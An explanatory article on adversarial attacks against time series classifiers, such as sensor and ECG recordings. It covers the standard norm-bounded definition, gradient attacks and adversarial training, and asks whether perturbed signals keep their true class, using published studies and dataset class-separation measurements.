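# Whether adversarial time series keep their true label, and how this is measured

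## What is an adversarial time series?

An adversarial time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat trace or the output of a motion sensor, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier (a program that sorts signals into classes) gives it a different label. Researchers make these signals to find a classifier's faults before anyone relies on it in medicine, food testing or machine monitoring. The subject grew out of work on images. In 2014 researchers reported that a change to a picture, often too small to see, could make a neural network name the wrong object, and within a few years others had tried the same methods on time series. Anyone can see that an altered photograph still shows a cat, but an altered sensor trace is harder to judge by eye. This matters because if the alteration has turned the signal into a genuine member of another class, the new label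 is correct and the attack has exposed no fault.

### Signals, scores and labels

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time. Each quantity that a device records is a channel, so a series with one channel is univariate and a series with several is multivariate. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) represents a signal as X, a table of n channels by T time steps. For example, *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) describes BasicMotions, a small dataset for which four students wore a smartwatch while they stood, walked, ran or played badminton. The watch recorded acceleration and rotation, each along three axes, ten times a second for ten seconds, so n is 6, T is 100, and one recording consists of 600 numbers. The recording's true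 label is the student's activity at the time.

A classifier F computes one score, called a logit, for each class from those 600 numbers. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the largest number. Suppose the logits for one recording are 3 for walking, 2 for running, 0 for badminton and −1 for standing. Softmax raises the constant e to each of these powers and divides each result by their total, which gives about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. The classifier predicts walking, whose logit is 1 higher than the logit for running.

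### The standard definition

Let X′ be the perturbed signal, the version of X that an attack has altered. X′ is an adversarial example of X if it meets two conditions:

‖X′ − X‖ ≤ ε and F(X′) ≠ F(X).

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is a limit that the experimenter sets. In words, X′ is within distance ε of the original and receives a different prediction. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two conditions.

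Most work on time series uses one of two norms to measure the change. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each time step. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change at any time step. Suppose we alter a univariate signal with four time steps, (0, 1, 0, −1), in three ways.

| Alteration | Change at each step | Perturbed signal | l2 | l-infinity |
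|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, −1.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lift | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | (0.1, 1.1, 0.1, −0.9) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Spike | 0, +0.2, 0, 0 | (0, 1.2, 0, −1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An l2 limit of 0.2 allows all three. An l-infinity limit of 0.1 allows the jitter and the lift but not the spike. Neither norm can distinguish the jitter from the lift, because both ignore the order and sign of the changes. On a wrist sensor, though, the jitter would look like a tremor and the lift like a constant offset. The l2 norm also grows with the length of the signal. Changing each of the 600 numbers in a BasicMotions recording by 0.1 still gives an l-infinity size of 0.1, but an l2 size of about 2.45.

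Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the precision of the data to judge how small a change should be. A digital image that stores 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the range from dark to light, so a classifier should not respond to a smaller change, provided that the classes are well separated. For handwritten digits they allowed a much larger change, a quarter of the full range, because each pixel is roughly either ink or no ink and people can still read the result. Both arguments are about images, but Ismail Fawaz and colleagues followed the image papers in setting ε to 0.1 for time series, as a rule of thumb.

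In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used norms as reasonable approximations of how people perceive images. They wrote that no distance measures human perception perfectly and that each domain needs its own distance.

### How an attack finds the change

Three attacks recur in the literature, and all use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss grows as the classifier assigns less probability to a signal's label. The gradient gives, for each measurement in the signal, the rate at which the loss rises as that measurement rises.

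The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

X′ = X + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at X).

The attack moves each measurement by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the lead of walking over running is a weighted sum of 600 measurements, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.05. Moving each measurement by 0.1 in the direction that reduces the lead shifts it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 600 = 3 logits, which is enough to reverse a lead of one logit. With 24 measurements instead of 600, the shift would be 0.12 logits, too small to change the prediction.

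Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times at a smaller size. After each step it recomputes the gradient and moves the signal back inside the permitted region if it has left. Under the l-infinity norm, this means clipping every value to within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points near the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better. The basic iterative method, used in several time series papers, is a similar attack that starts from the original signal.

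The Carlini-Wagner attack sets no limit ε in advance. It looks for the smallest change δ that achieves the misclassification, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(X + δ).

The term f measures how far the attack is from success. It is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the class the attacker wants. For the walking recording above, with running as the wanted class, f starts at 3 − 2 = 1 and reaches zero when the running logit equals the highest other logit. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works. The attack therefore determines the size of the change, which varies from one signal to the next.

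In that example the attack is targeted, because the attacker picks the new label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any label other than the original, so a walking recording could be classified as either badminton or standing. Targeted attacks are harder. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks, and Belkhouja and Doppa also used them in their experiments.

### Adversarial training

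The usual defence is to train the classifier on attacks. In each round of training, the experimenter attacks the current classifier, gives every perturbed signal the label of the signal it came from, and adjusts the classifier to predict that label. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested optimisations, in which the inner one finds the permitted change with the highest loss and the outer one chooses the classifier's parameters to minimise that loss. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this defence to cut the error rate under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. But nobody inspects the perturbed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to asking for labels on new points, with the human labeller replaced by a rule that "copies labels from nearby points". If a perturbed signal has left its class, the copied label is wrong and the classifier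 is trained on an error.

### The test data

Nearly all of the experiments use data from two public archives. The University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive holds univariate series. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) report in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that it opened with 16 datasets in 2002 and grew to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. The University of East Anglia (UEA) archive holds multivariate series and began in 2018 with 30 datasets, including BasicMotions. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) expanded the UEA archive to 133 problems and renamed it the Multiverse archive. Most papers on adversarial time series predate that expansion and use the older datasets.

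Two features of the UCR archive affect how to interpret the attacks. The archivists z-normalised most of its series, shifting and rescaling each one to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a limit of ε = 0.1 permits a change of up to a tenth of a standard deviation at every time step. The archive also places every series in exactly one class and has no label for "none of these". Dau and colleagues report that others have criticised this, with cricket umpires as the example. The data contain twelve hand signals, but for perhaps 99% of a real game the umpire is not signalling, and a practical system would need a thirteenth class for that. An attack could likewise push a series out of its class without pushing it into any other, and the archive would have no label for it.

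### From images to time series

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found only one earlier attack on time series classification, a 2018 study of a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. They took the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method from image research and tested both against a ResNet, a deep neural network that was then among the most accurate time series classifiers, on all 85 UCR datasets of the time. The attacks lowered its accuracy by an average of 43.2% and 56.89% respectively. In one dataset, the task is to tell Robusta coffee beans from the more expensive Arabica using spectrographs, which the archive treats as time series. The fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy on this dataset from 100% to 50%. Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 steps, was the second hardest dataset to attack and needed an ε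 of 0.3 or more, which is consistent with attacks working by adding up many small changes.

These attacks need the classifier's gradient, and many traditional time series classifiers have none. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, therefore trained a neural network to imitate the classifier under attack. They then trained a second network, again a design from image research, to turn ordinary signals into ones that the imitation misclassifies. The original classifier also misclassified many of those signals. Every classifier they tried was vulnerable on all 42 of the UCR datasets they used, including a nearest-neighbour method that compares signals by dynamic time warping, a dissimilarity measure that stretches or compresses time to find the best match. They remarked in passing that people can label natural images relatively easily, but that telling classes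 of time series apart may take expertise.

Image attacks are still the standard comparison for attacks on time series. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) tested their own attack on pen movements against the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They observed that most time series attacks are adapted from image attacks. They also noted that the texture of a photograph can hide small noise, but a pen stroke is smooth, so a change with a small norm can be visible as jitter.

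A signal can jitter visibly and keep its true label, just as a shaky letter "a" is still an "a". The more serious problem is that neither condition of the standard definition mentions the true label of X′. A computer can check both from X, X′ and the classifier alone. Belkhouja and Doppa therefore set themselves a stricter goal. A valid adversarial example must belong to "the semantic space of the true class label", meaning the set of all signals that rightly bear that label. For BasicMotions, the semantic space of walking includes every six-channel trace that counts as walking, even those that none of the four students produced. Belkhouja and Doppa warn that a change within a norm bound can move a signal out of this space and into another class. Suppose an attack alters a walking trace by no more than ε and the classifier now labels it running. The attack has succeeded by the standard definition,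 but if a runner's wrist would produce the altered trace, the new label is correct.

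## When has a signal kept its true label, and when has only the prediction changed?

Three labels matter when we judge an attack on a walking trace: the original signal's true label c(X), the classifier's prediction F(X′) on the perturbed signal, and the perturbed signal's true label c(X′). The dataset supplies c(X), and running the classifier gives F(X′). No dataset contains c(X′), because X′ did not exist until the attack created it. The classifier is wrong on the perturbed signal when F(X′) differs from c(X′), whatever it predicted for the original.

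### Four outcomes of an attack

GunPoint, a UCR dataset with two classes, illustrates both outcomes. An actor either draws a gun or only points, and the series records the hand's movement. According to *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (2020), a small bump at the start of the trace marks the drawing of the gun, and a small dip at the end suggests that the hand has moved past the holster because there is no gun. If a classifier labels a gun trace correctly, an attack could change the prediction by adding a faint tremor while the arm is raised. The bump would remain, so the true label would still be gun. An attack that flattened the bump and added a dip could change the true label as well, because the trace would then have the features of pointing.

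| | Prediction stays "gun" | Prediction becomes "point" |
|---|---|---|
| **Tremor added: the trace still shows a gun** | The classifier is right | The classifier is wrong, and the trace is a valid adversarial example |
| **Bump removed, dip added: the trace now shows pointing** | The classifier is wrong, because it missed a real change | The classifier is right |

An attack's success rate is the share of signals whose prediction changes, so it counts everything in the right-hand column. Suppose an attack changes the predictions for 120 of 200 correctly classified gun traces, a success rate of 60%. An expert then examines all 200 perturbed traces and finds that 45 of those 120 now show pointing. The new predictions for those 45 are correct, so only 75 of the 200 traces, or 37.5%, are valid adversarial examples. If the expert also finds pointing in 10 of the 80 traces whose prediction stayed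 the same, the classifier is wrong about those 10, but the success rate counts them as resistance to the attack.

Accuracy under attack has the same weakness, because experimenters score the new predictions against the original labels. The drops in accuracy that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues measured on the UCR archive therefore include any signals whose true class changed, and nobody knows how many did. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this problem in *TSFool*, their attack on recurrent neural networks. They write that an attack "somewhat fails" if the perturbed signal ends up closer to the wrong class than to its original class, since the new prediction is then unsurprising.

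With more than two classes, the true label and the prediction can both change and still disagree. If an attack turns a walking trace into a running trace and the classifier labels it badminton, the classifier is wrong, but the trace is not a valid adversarial example because its true label is no longer walking.

### Definitions of adversarial risk

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by which label they compare with F(X′). Each defines risk as the probability that a randomly drawn signal X has at least one neighbour X′ within distance r that meets the definition's condition.

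| Definition | Condition on X′ |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | F(X′) ≠ F(X) |
| Corrupted instance | F(X′) ≠ c(X) |
| Error region | F(X′) ≠ c(X′) |
| Fixed true label | F(X) = c(X) = c(X′) and F(X′) ≠ c(X) |

The standard definition of an adversarial example, prediction change, requires only that the classifier label X′ differently from X. The corrupted-instance definition treats X′ as a damaged copy of X, so the classifier must recover the true label of X. The error-region definition requires the classifier's label for X′ to differ from the true label of X′. Diochnos and colleagues showed that the three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every original signal and no change within r alters the true label. They call the second assumption "truth proximity" and note that it does not hold in general. They recommend the error-region definition as the default.

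The fixed-label definition, from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), is the closest formal counterpart to a valid adversarial example. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision for photographs, gives the original and perturbed signals the same label. The definition also excludes signals that the attacked classifier got wrong before the attack, since those are ordinary errors.

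Suggala and colleagues responded to a claim that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose two signals lie closer together than ε but have different true labels. A classifier that labels both correctly must change its prediction between them, and the prediction-change definition counts this as a failure of robustness even though both predictions are right. They proved that the conflict disappears under their own definition if the reference is a Bayes optimal classifier, one that always picks the most probable class for the signal. The best solution to the training objective is then also Bayes optimal, whatever weight the objective gives to robustness.

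An example shows how much the four definitions can differ. A sensor on a machine produces signals of the form (0, p, 0), and the machine is truly faulty when the peak p is at least 1.0. A badly calibrated classifier reports a fault only when p is at least 1.3. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.2.

| Peak of the original | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Fixed true label |
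|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (normal) | no | no | yes | no |
| 1.05 (faulty) | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1.25 (faulty) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1.40 (faulty) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Risk** | **2/4** | **3/4** | **4/4** | **1/4** |

Raising the peak from 0.90 to 1.05 creates a real fault that the classifier misses, which counts only under the error-region definition. The classifier already misses the faults at 1.05 and 1.25. At 1.25, the attacker can change the prediction only by raising the peak to 1.3 or more. This corrects the classifier's mistake but still counts as a success under the prediction-change definition. Lowering the peak from 1.40 to 1.20 makes the classifier miss a fault that is still there, and this is the only valid adversarial example of the four.

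If a perfect classifier, with its threshold at 1.0, replaces the faulty one, the peaks at 0.90 and 1.05 can both cross that threshold. The prediction-change risk is therefore 2/4, the same as for the faulty classifier. The corrupted-instance risk is also 2/4, but the error-region and fixed-label risks are zero. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the success rate alone which of the two classifiers needs repair.

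Measuring safety by prediction change can also make a classifier look much safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output yes only if every feature on a list is present, using random strings of zeros and ones as inputs. Suppose the true rule lists 2 features and the learned rule lists 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, but at most 3 to produce an input it misclassifies. This is because the learned rule nearly always outputs no, and a few flips are enough to make the correct output yes.

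### When the class changes but the prediction does not

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of miss, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example: an attacker changes an input's true label, but the prediction stays the same. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. It is perfectly robust by the standard definition because no attack can change its prediction, but it misses every change of class.

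Their less extreme case is a classifier that separates 500-dimensional points on a sphere of radius 1 from those on a sphere of radius 1.3, but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It scores nearly 100% on test data, yet an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output, by altering only the ignored coordinates. A GunPoint classifier that ignored the last few time steps would likewise miss a dip added there.

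Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested trained networks on handwritten digits. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then made the original more like it within a norm bound. They also edited some images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With an l-infinity limit of 0.4, the label changed for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones.

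They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. On the 100 automatic edits, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave the edited images only 63% of the time. On the manual edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same prediction even for changes that altered the correct label.

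Tramèr and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between distance and class. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that moves a given signal into another class. A classifier whose prediction stays constant beyond ε* mislabels the signal after that change. If its prediction stays constant only up to ε*, larger changes that preserve the class may still alter the prediction. In GunPoint, shifting the whole trace slightly later can produce a larger Euclidean distance than flattening the bump, although only the flattening affects the class.

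A better distance would remove the problem if it always placed a signal closer to every member of its own class than to any member of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example. The proof concerns a distance that works for every possible input. A distance may still be good enough for small changes to a particular dataset, but that has to be checked against labels from another source.

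In their experiments, the networks that resisted ordinary attacks better were worse at detecting real changes of class. Training on slightly rotated and shifted images helped, but those networks still did worse than an undefended one. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) still listed no method that improved resistance to invariance-based examples while preserving resistance to ordinary ones. These results come from images, but the argument about ε* applies equally to time series. How often it matters there depends on the size of the limit relative to the gaps between classes.

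### Who or what decides the true label?

All the definitions except prediction change rely on c, so they need an authority on the true label, which researchers call an oracle. For a time series, whether an attack counts as valid can depend on the choice of oracle.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, considered attackers who alter electrocardiograms (ECGs) after the recording, such as a cardiologist who wants to deceive an insurer's checking system or a hacker who intercepts data on its way to a diagnostic service. Suppose the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the attacker edits the file until it shows a regular one. If the oracle is what the heart did, the edit cannot change the true label and a prediction of "normal" is an error, but if the oracle is a cardiologist who sees only the altered trace, "normal" is correct.

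| Oracle | Basis of the label | Can editing a stored recording change the label? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded event | What the patient, wearer or machine did | No | Gives no information about what the altered trace shows |
| Expert | A trained reading of the trace | Yes | Experts disagree and cannot see some classes |
| Lay viewer | The visible shape of the trace | Yes | Can compare shapes but often cannot name the class |
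| Ideal classifier | The most probable class given the trace | Yes | Nobody has one, and it has no answer for signals that never occur |

Most activity datasets get their labels from a record of the event. In *CAPTURE-24* (2024), volunteers wore a wrist accelerometer for about a day, and annotators labelled the data using images from a wearable camera and, for the night, sleep diaries. Hota, Chatterjee and Chakraborty explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Virtual Annotators for Time-series Physical Sensing Data* (2024) that annotators need video or sound because the raw numbers are "often too obfuscated even for an expert". These records are imperfect because the clocks of the camera and the sensor may disagree, and because running and jogging can look alike on video even though their accelerometer readings differ clearly.

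If the event is the oracle, c(X′) always equals c(X) for a stored recording, so the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions become the same. This oracle suits questions about security. If a hospital wants to know whether someone could trick its system into sending a sick patient home, it doesn't matter whether the altered trace looks healthy. But this oracle also accepts what Chen and colleagues call a substitution attack, in which the attacker replaces the patient's ECG with a healthy person's. The classifier reads the healthy trace correctly but gets the patient's condition wrong. Retraining the classifier would not help, so the remedy is to check where the file came from, for example by comparing it with the patient's earlier recordings.

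The recorded event can also reasonably determine the true label when the perturbation represents noise. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a network that helps operators at CERN align a crystal, which steers stray particles out of the beam. Two detectors record particle losses as the crystal rotates, and the network uses these recordings to classify whether the crystal has reached the right angle. They count a perturbed recording as adversarial if the prediction changes, but they limit the perturbations to a model of electronic noise and beam fluctuations. Such noise does not turn the crystal, so its alignment stays the same. However, the training labels came from experts who read the recordings, and strong enough noise could hide the peak they look for.

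Experts judge the trace itself, so they can assess whether an alteration has moved it into another class, but they can be wrong. In *Cardiologist-level interpretable knowledge-fused deep neural network for automatic arrhythmia diagnosis*, three cardiologists read 1,261 ECGs. Each disagreed with the reference labels on 2.6% to 4.3% of individual label decisions, and any two disagreed with each other on 1.6% to 3%. If an attack changes the true class of only a few percent of signals, a single expert's errors could hide the effect or create a false one.

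For some classes, experts cannot check a signal's label by looking at it. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists conditions that neural networks now predict from ECGs although doctors do not traditionally diagnose them that way, including high blood potassium and weak pumping of the heart. A cardiologist cannot tell by looking whether a perturbed trace still belongs to the high-potassium class, and a blood test gives only the original trace's label.

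Lay viewers are cheaper and easier to recruit, but they are less useful for sensor data than for photographs. *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Wearables* (2024) describes sensor data as much harder to label than images and rules out crowdsourcing. Still, people can sometimes read plots of sensor data. In *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), some volunteers recorded the times of their own journeys using a watch set to the wrong time, and researchers corrected the times by finding the changes of activity in the sensor data by eye. This was easier than naming the activity from the trace alone, because the researchers already knew which activities to expect and for how long.

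Suggala and colleagues use an ideal classifier as the reference in their proofs. It is based on the probability of each class for every signal that occurs in practice. A signal that never occurs has no such probabilities, so the theory doesn't define its label. Tramèr and colleagues handle this by giving their oracle an extra "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. The UCR archive has no such class, so a badly distorted GunPoint trace still counts as either gun or point.

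Belkhouja and Doppa warn that a small perturbation can push a signal out of its semantic space. They must have in mind an oracle that judges the trace, because under the event oracle no change made after the recording can alter the label. The relevant test is therefore which event would most probably have produced the altered trace. The ideal classifier would answer that exactly, and experts, viewers and computed measures can only approximate it.

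### Similarity, imperceptibility and realism

Papers on adversarial examples often support the claim that an input kept its true label with evidence that the change was small, that nobody noticed it, or that the result looks real. These are different properties from keeping the label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separated some of them in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by asking what a real attacker needs. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter. They can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers will accept visible changes as long as they can still follow the fight. This attacker has to preserve the content but doesn't have to keep the change small or invisible.

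**Similarity** means closeness to the original under some distance measure. A signal can be far from the original and still keep its class. For example, adding 1 to each of 100 time steps gives an l2 distance of 10 but leaves the shape the same. Dau and colleagues point out that in GunPoint, an actor in high heels or a camera with a different zoom would change the height of the trace without changing what the hand did, so they z-normalise the data to remove such differences.

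Chen and colleagues designed a measure that ignores constant shifts. It computes the variance of the differences between the change at each time step and the change at the next. In the earlier four-step example, it is zero for the lift of 0.1 at every step and about 0.036 for the jitter of the same size, so it distinguishes two alterations that the norms could not. But it is also zero for a perturbation that rises in a straight line, however steep. If the classes were "steady temperature" and "rising temperature", such a ramp would change the true label and still score zero, the best possible value.

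**Imperceptibility** means that an observer does not notice the change. In the machine example, raising a peak from 0.99 to 1.01 is invisible on most plots but turns a normal signal into a faulty one. Conversely, a visible change may not alter the diagnosis. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) therefore asked clinicians whether they could tell a trace altered by smoothed perturbations from the original and, separately, whether the two belonged to the same class. The clinicians picked out the altered trace 62% of the time, somewhat better than guessing, but judged nearly all pairs to be of the same class.

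**Realism** means that the signal could have come from a real source. A healthy person's ECG is realistic, but substituting it for a patient's changes the class that the trace shows. Artificial signals can also look real. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists tried to tell real ECGs from computer-generated ones in a set of 50 and were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The generated ECGs included both healthy hearts and heart attacks, so looking real did not show which class a trace belonged to.

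A signal can also keep its class when no real measurement could have produced it. The CERN network receives each window of data after z-normalisation, so the mean of each channel is always zero. If an attacker adds 0.1 to every normalised value, the mean becomes 0.1, which no detector reading could produce. The curve still has the same shape, and an expert would give it the same label. Fink and colleagues call such inputs infeasible and avoid them by applying their attacks before normalisation. This makes their robustness estimates more relevant to the real machine, but it does not show whether a perturbed signal has kept its class.

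## Are the classes far enough apart for small changes to be safe?

A norm bound protects the true label only if no signal of another class lies inside it. Researchers can check part of this from a labelled dataset by measuring how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues did this for images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) and found gaps several times larger than the changes the usual attacks make. Belkhouja and Doppa made the same comparison for time series and found pairs of classes no further apart than the changes attacks make. This is one of their main reasons for distrusting norm bounds. The comparison matters only if the oracle judges the altered trace.

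### The test step by step

The class separation is the smallest distance between any two signals in the dataset that have different labels. The experimenter compares it with the limit ε, or with the size of the changes an attack made.

The machine from earlier produces signals of the form (0, p, 0) and is truly faulty when the peak p is at least 1.0. Suppose a dataset contains two normal signals, with peaks of 0.6 and 0.8, and two faulty ones, with peaks of 1.6 and 1.9. The closest two signals with different labels have peaks of 0.8 and 1.6, so the separation is 0.8. The ball around a signal is the set of all signals within ε of it.

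| Limit | Balls around signals with different labels |
|---|---|
| ε below 0.4 (half the separation) | They do not overlap |
| ε from 0.4 up to 0.8 | Some overlap, but none contains a recorded signal with another label |
| ε of 0.8 or more | At least one contains a recorded signal with another label |

The first row follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose some perturbed signal X′ lay within ε of both X and Z, which have different labels. The direct distance from X to Z cannot exceed the distance by way of X′, so

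‖X − Z‖ ≤ ‖X − X′‖ + ‖X′ − Z‖ ≤ 2ε.

If ε is less than half the separation, no two signals with different labels are within 2ε of each other, so no such X′ exists.

Overlap is a problem in adversarial training because each altered signal is given the label of its original. With ε at 0.5, an attack can turn both the 0.8 signal and the 1.6 signal into one with a peak of 1.2, and the classifier would then have to learn two labels for the same input. Yang and colleagues call a dataset r-separated if examples with different labels are at least 2r apart, and they proved that this conflict then disappears for changes of up to r. Their proof uses a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input. An original signal is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change of size r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so no other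 class becomes nearer.

The proof shows that a classifier can give each ball a single label, but that label may not be correct throughout the ball. With ε at 0.3, the ball around the 0.8 signal extends up to 1.1 and the ball around the 1.6 signal extends down to 1.3, so the two do not overlap. Yet raising the peak from 0.8 to 1.05 creates a real fault, because the true boundary is only 0.2 away from the normal signal. The dataset has no recording close enough to reveal this. Adding recordings can reduce the measured separation but never increase it, so, provided the labels are right, the separation in a dataset is never smaller than the true gap between the semantic spaces. A limit is therefore unsafe if it reaches a correctly labelled signal of another class, and it may be unsafe even if it is below half the separation.

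### Image datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in four image datasets under the l-infinity norm: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet (both photographs of objects and animals). They compared training images with one another and test images with training images. The table gives the smaller of the two separations, which for every dataset is the one among training images.

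| Dataset | Usual attack limit ε | Separation | Half the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All four limits are below half the separation, r, though for SVHN r is only about 1.5 times the limit. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) overstates the margin by giving r as three to seven times the usual limit. In Yang and colleagues' paper, that ratio describes the full separation, 2r.

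MNIST also provides direct evidence that labels can change within a limit that passes the test. Tramèr and colleagues, whose edited digits the previous section described, also tried an l-infinity limit of 0.3, below half the separation. People still saw a new digit in 21% of the automatic edits and 26% of the manual ones. The automatic method looked for nearby digits among slightly shifted and rotated copies of the training images, and most of those copies are not in the dataset. Time series datasets have similar gaps because they include each movement at only a few of its possible starting times.

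A large separation can also come from having few examples in a space with many dimensions. To check, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured again. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance between differently labelled images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, so the real classes are further apart than random groups. But the average distance from an image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. A typical CIFAR-10 image is far from every other image, whatever their labels, so the average distance is weak evidence that the classes are far apart.

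### Three time series datasets

The published comparisons for time series cover three datasets. Belkhouja and Doppa examined Chlorine Concentration, which is univariate, and HAPT, which contains smartphone recordings of activities and posture changes. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, examined WISDM, which contains accelerometer recordings of activities.

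| Dataset | Channels × steps | Distance between signals with different labels | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine Concentration | 1 × 166 | Some pairs within l2 0.3 | Fast gradient sign method: about 0.3 on average, at ε = 0.3 |
| HAPT | 6 × 200 | Many pairs closer than l-infinity 1.5 | Carlini-Wagner: at least l-infinity 1.5 for several signals |
| WISDM | 3 × 200 | Some pairs within l2 2 | Projected gradient descent or fast gradient sign method: ε of at least 2 for over 70% of signals |

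In the image datasets, the classes were separated by at least three times the attack limit, but here the closest pairs from different classes are no further apart than the size of the attack's change. Belkhouja and Doppa report similar findings for most of their other datasets but give no figures.

The Chlorine Concentration comparison depends on whether "about 0.3" is the l2 length of the whole change or the size of the change at each step. Belkhouja and Doppa describe an earlier use of the fast gradient sign method as bounded by the l2 norm. If 0.3 is an l2 length, the attack changes each of the 166 steps by about 0.023 on average, and its total change matches the distance between the closest pairs. The standard method, however, changes every step by exactly ε. A change of 0.3 at each step has an l2 length of 0.3 × √166, or about 3.9, which is 13 times the distance between those pairs.

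Under both readings, the permitted region contains a signal with another label. Two signals within l2 0.3 of each other cannot differ by more than 0.3 at any single step, so an attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 could turn one exactly into the other. But under the l-infinity reading, the attack moves the signal an l2 distance of 3.9, so the result is at least 3.6 from the neighbour with the other label, nearly as far as it is from the original. The comparison therefore doesn't show which class the result belongs to, if any.

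Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that norm-bounded attacks "will create" signals of a different class. Their distances support the weaker claim that, on this dataset, a limit of 0.3 does not prevent an attack from creating such signals. Showing that attacks do create them would require labels for the perturbed signals.

For HAPT, the two figures may describe different signals. Suppose signal A is 1.0 away from its nearest neighbour with a different label, and signal B is 4.0 away from its nearest such neighbour. An attack changes A by 0.2 and B by 1.5. The largest change (1.5) is then greater than the smallest distance (1.0), yet neither signal has moved half the distance to its neighbour. This could easily happen with the Carlini-Wagner attack, because it makes its largest changes to the signals that are hardest to misclassify, and those may be furthest from other classes.

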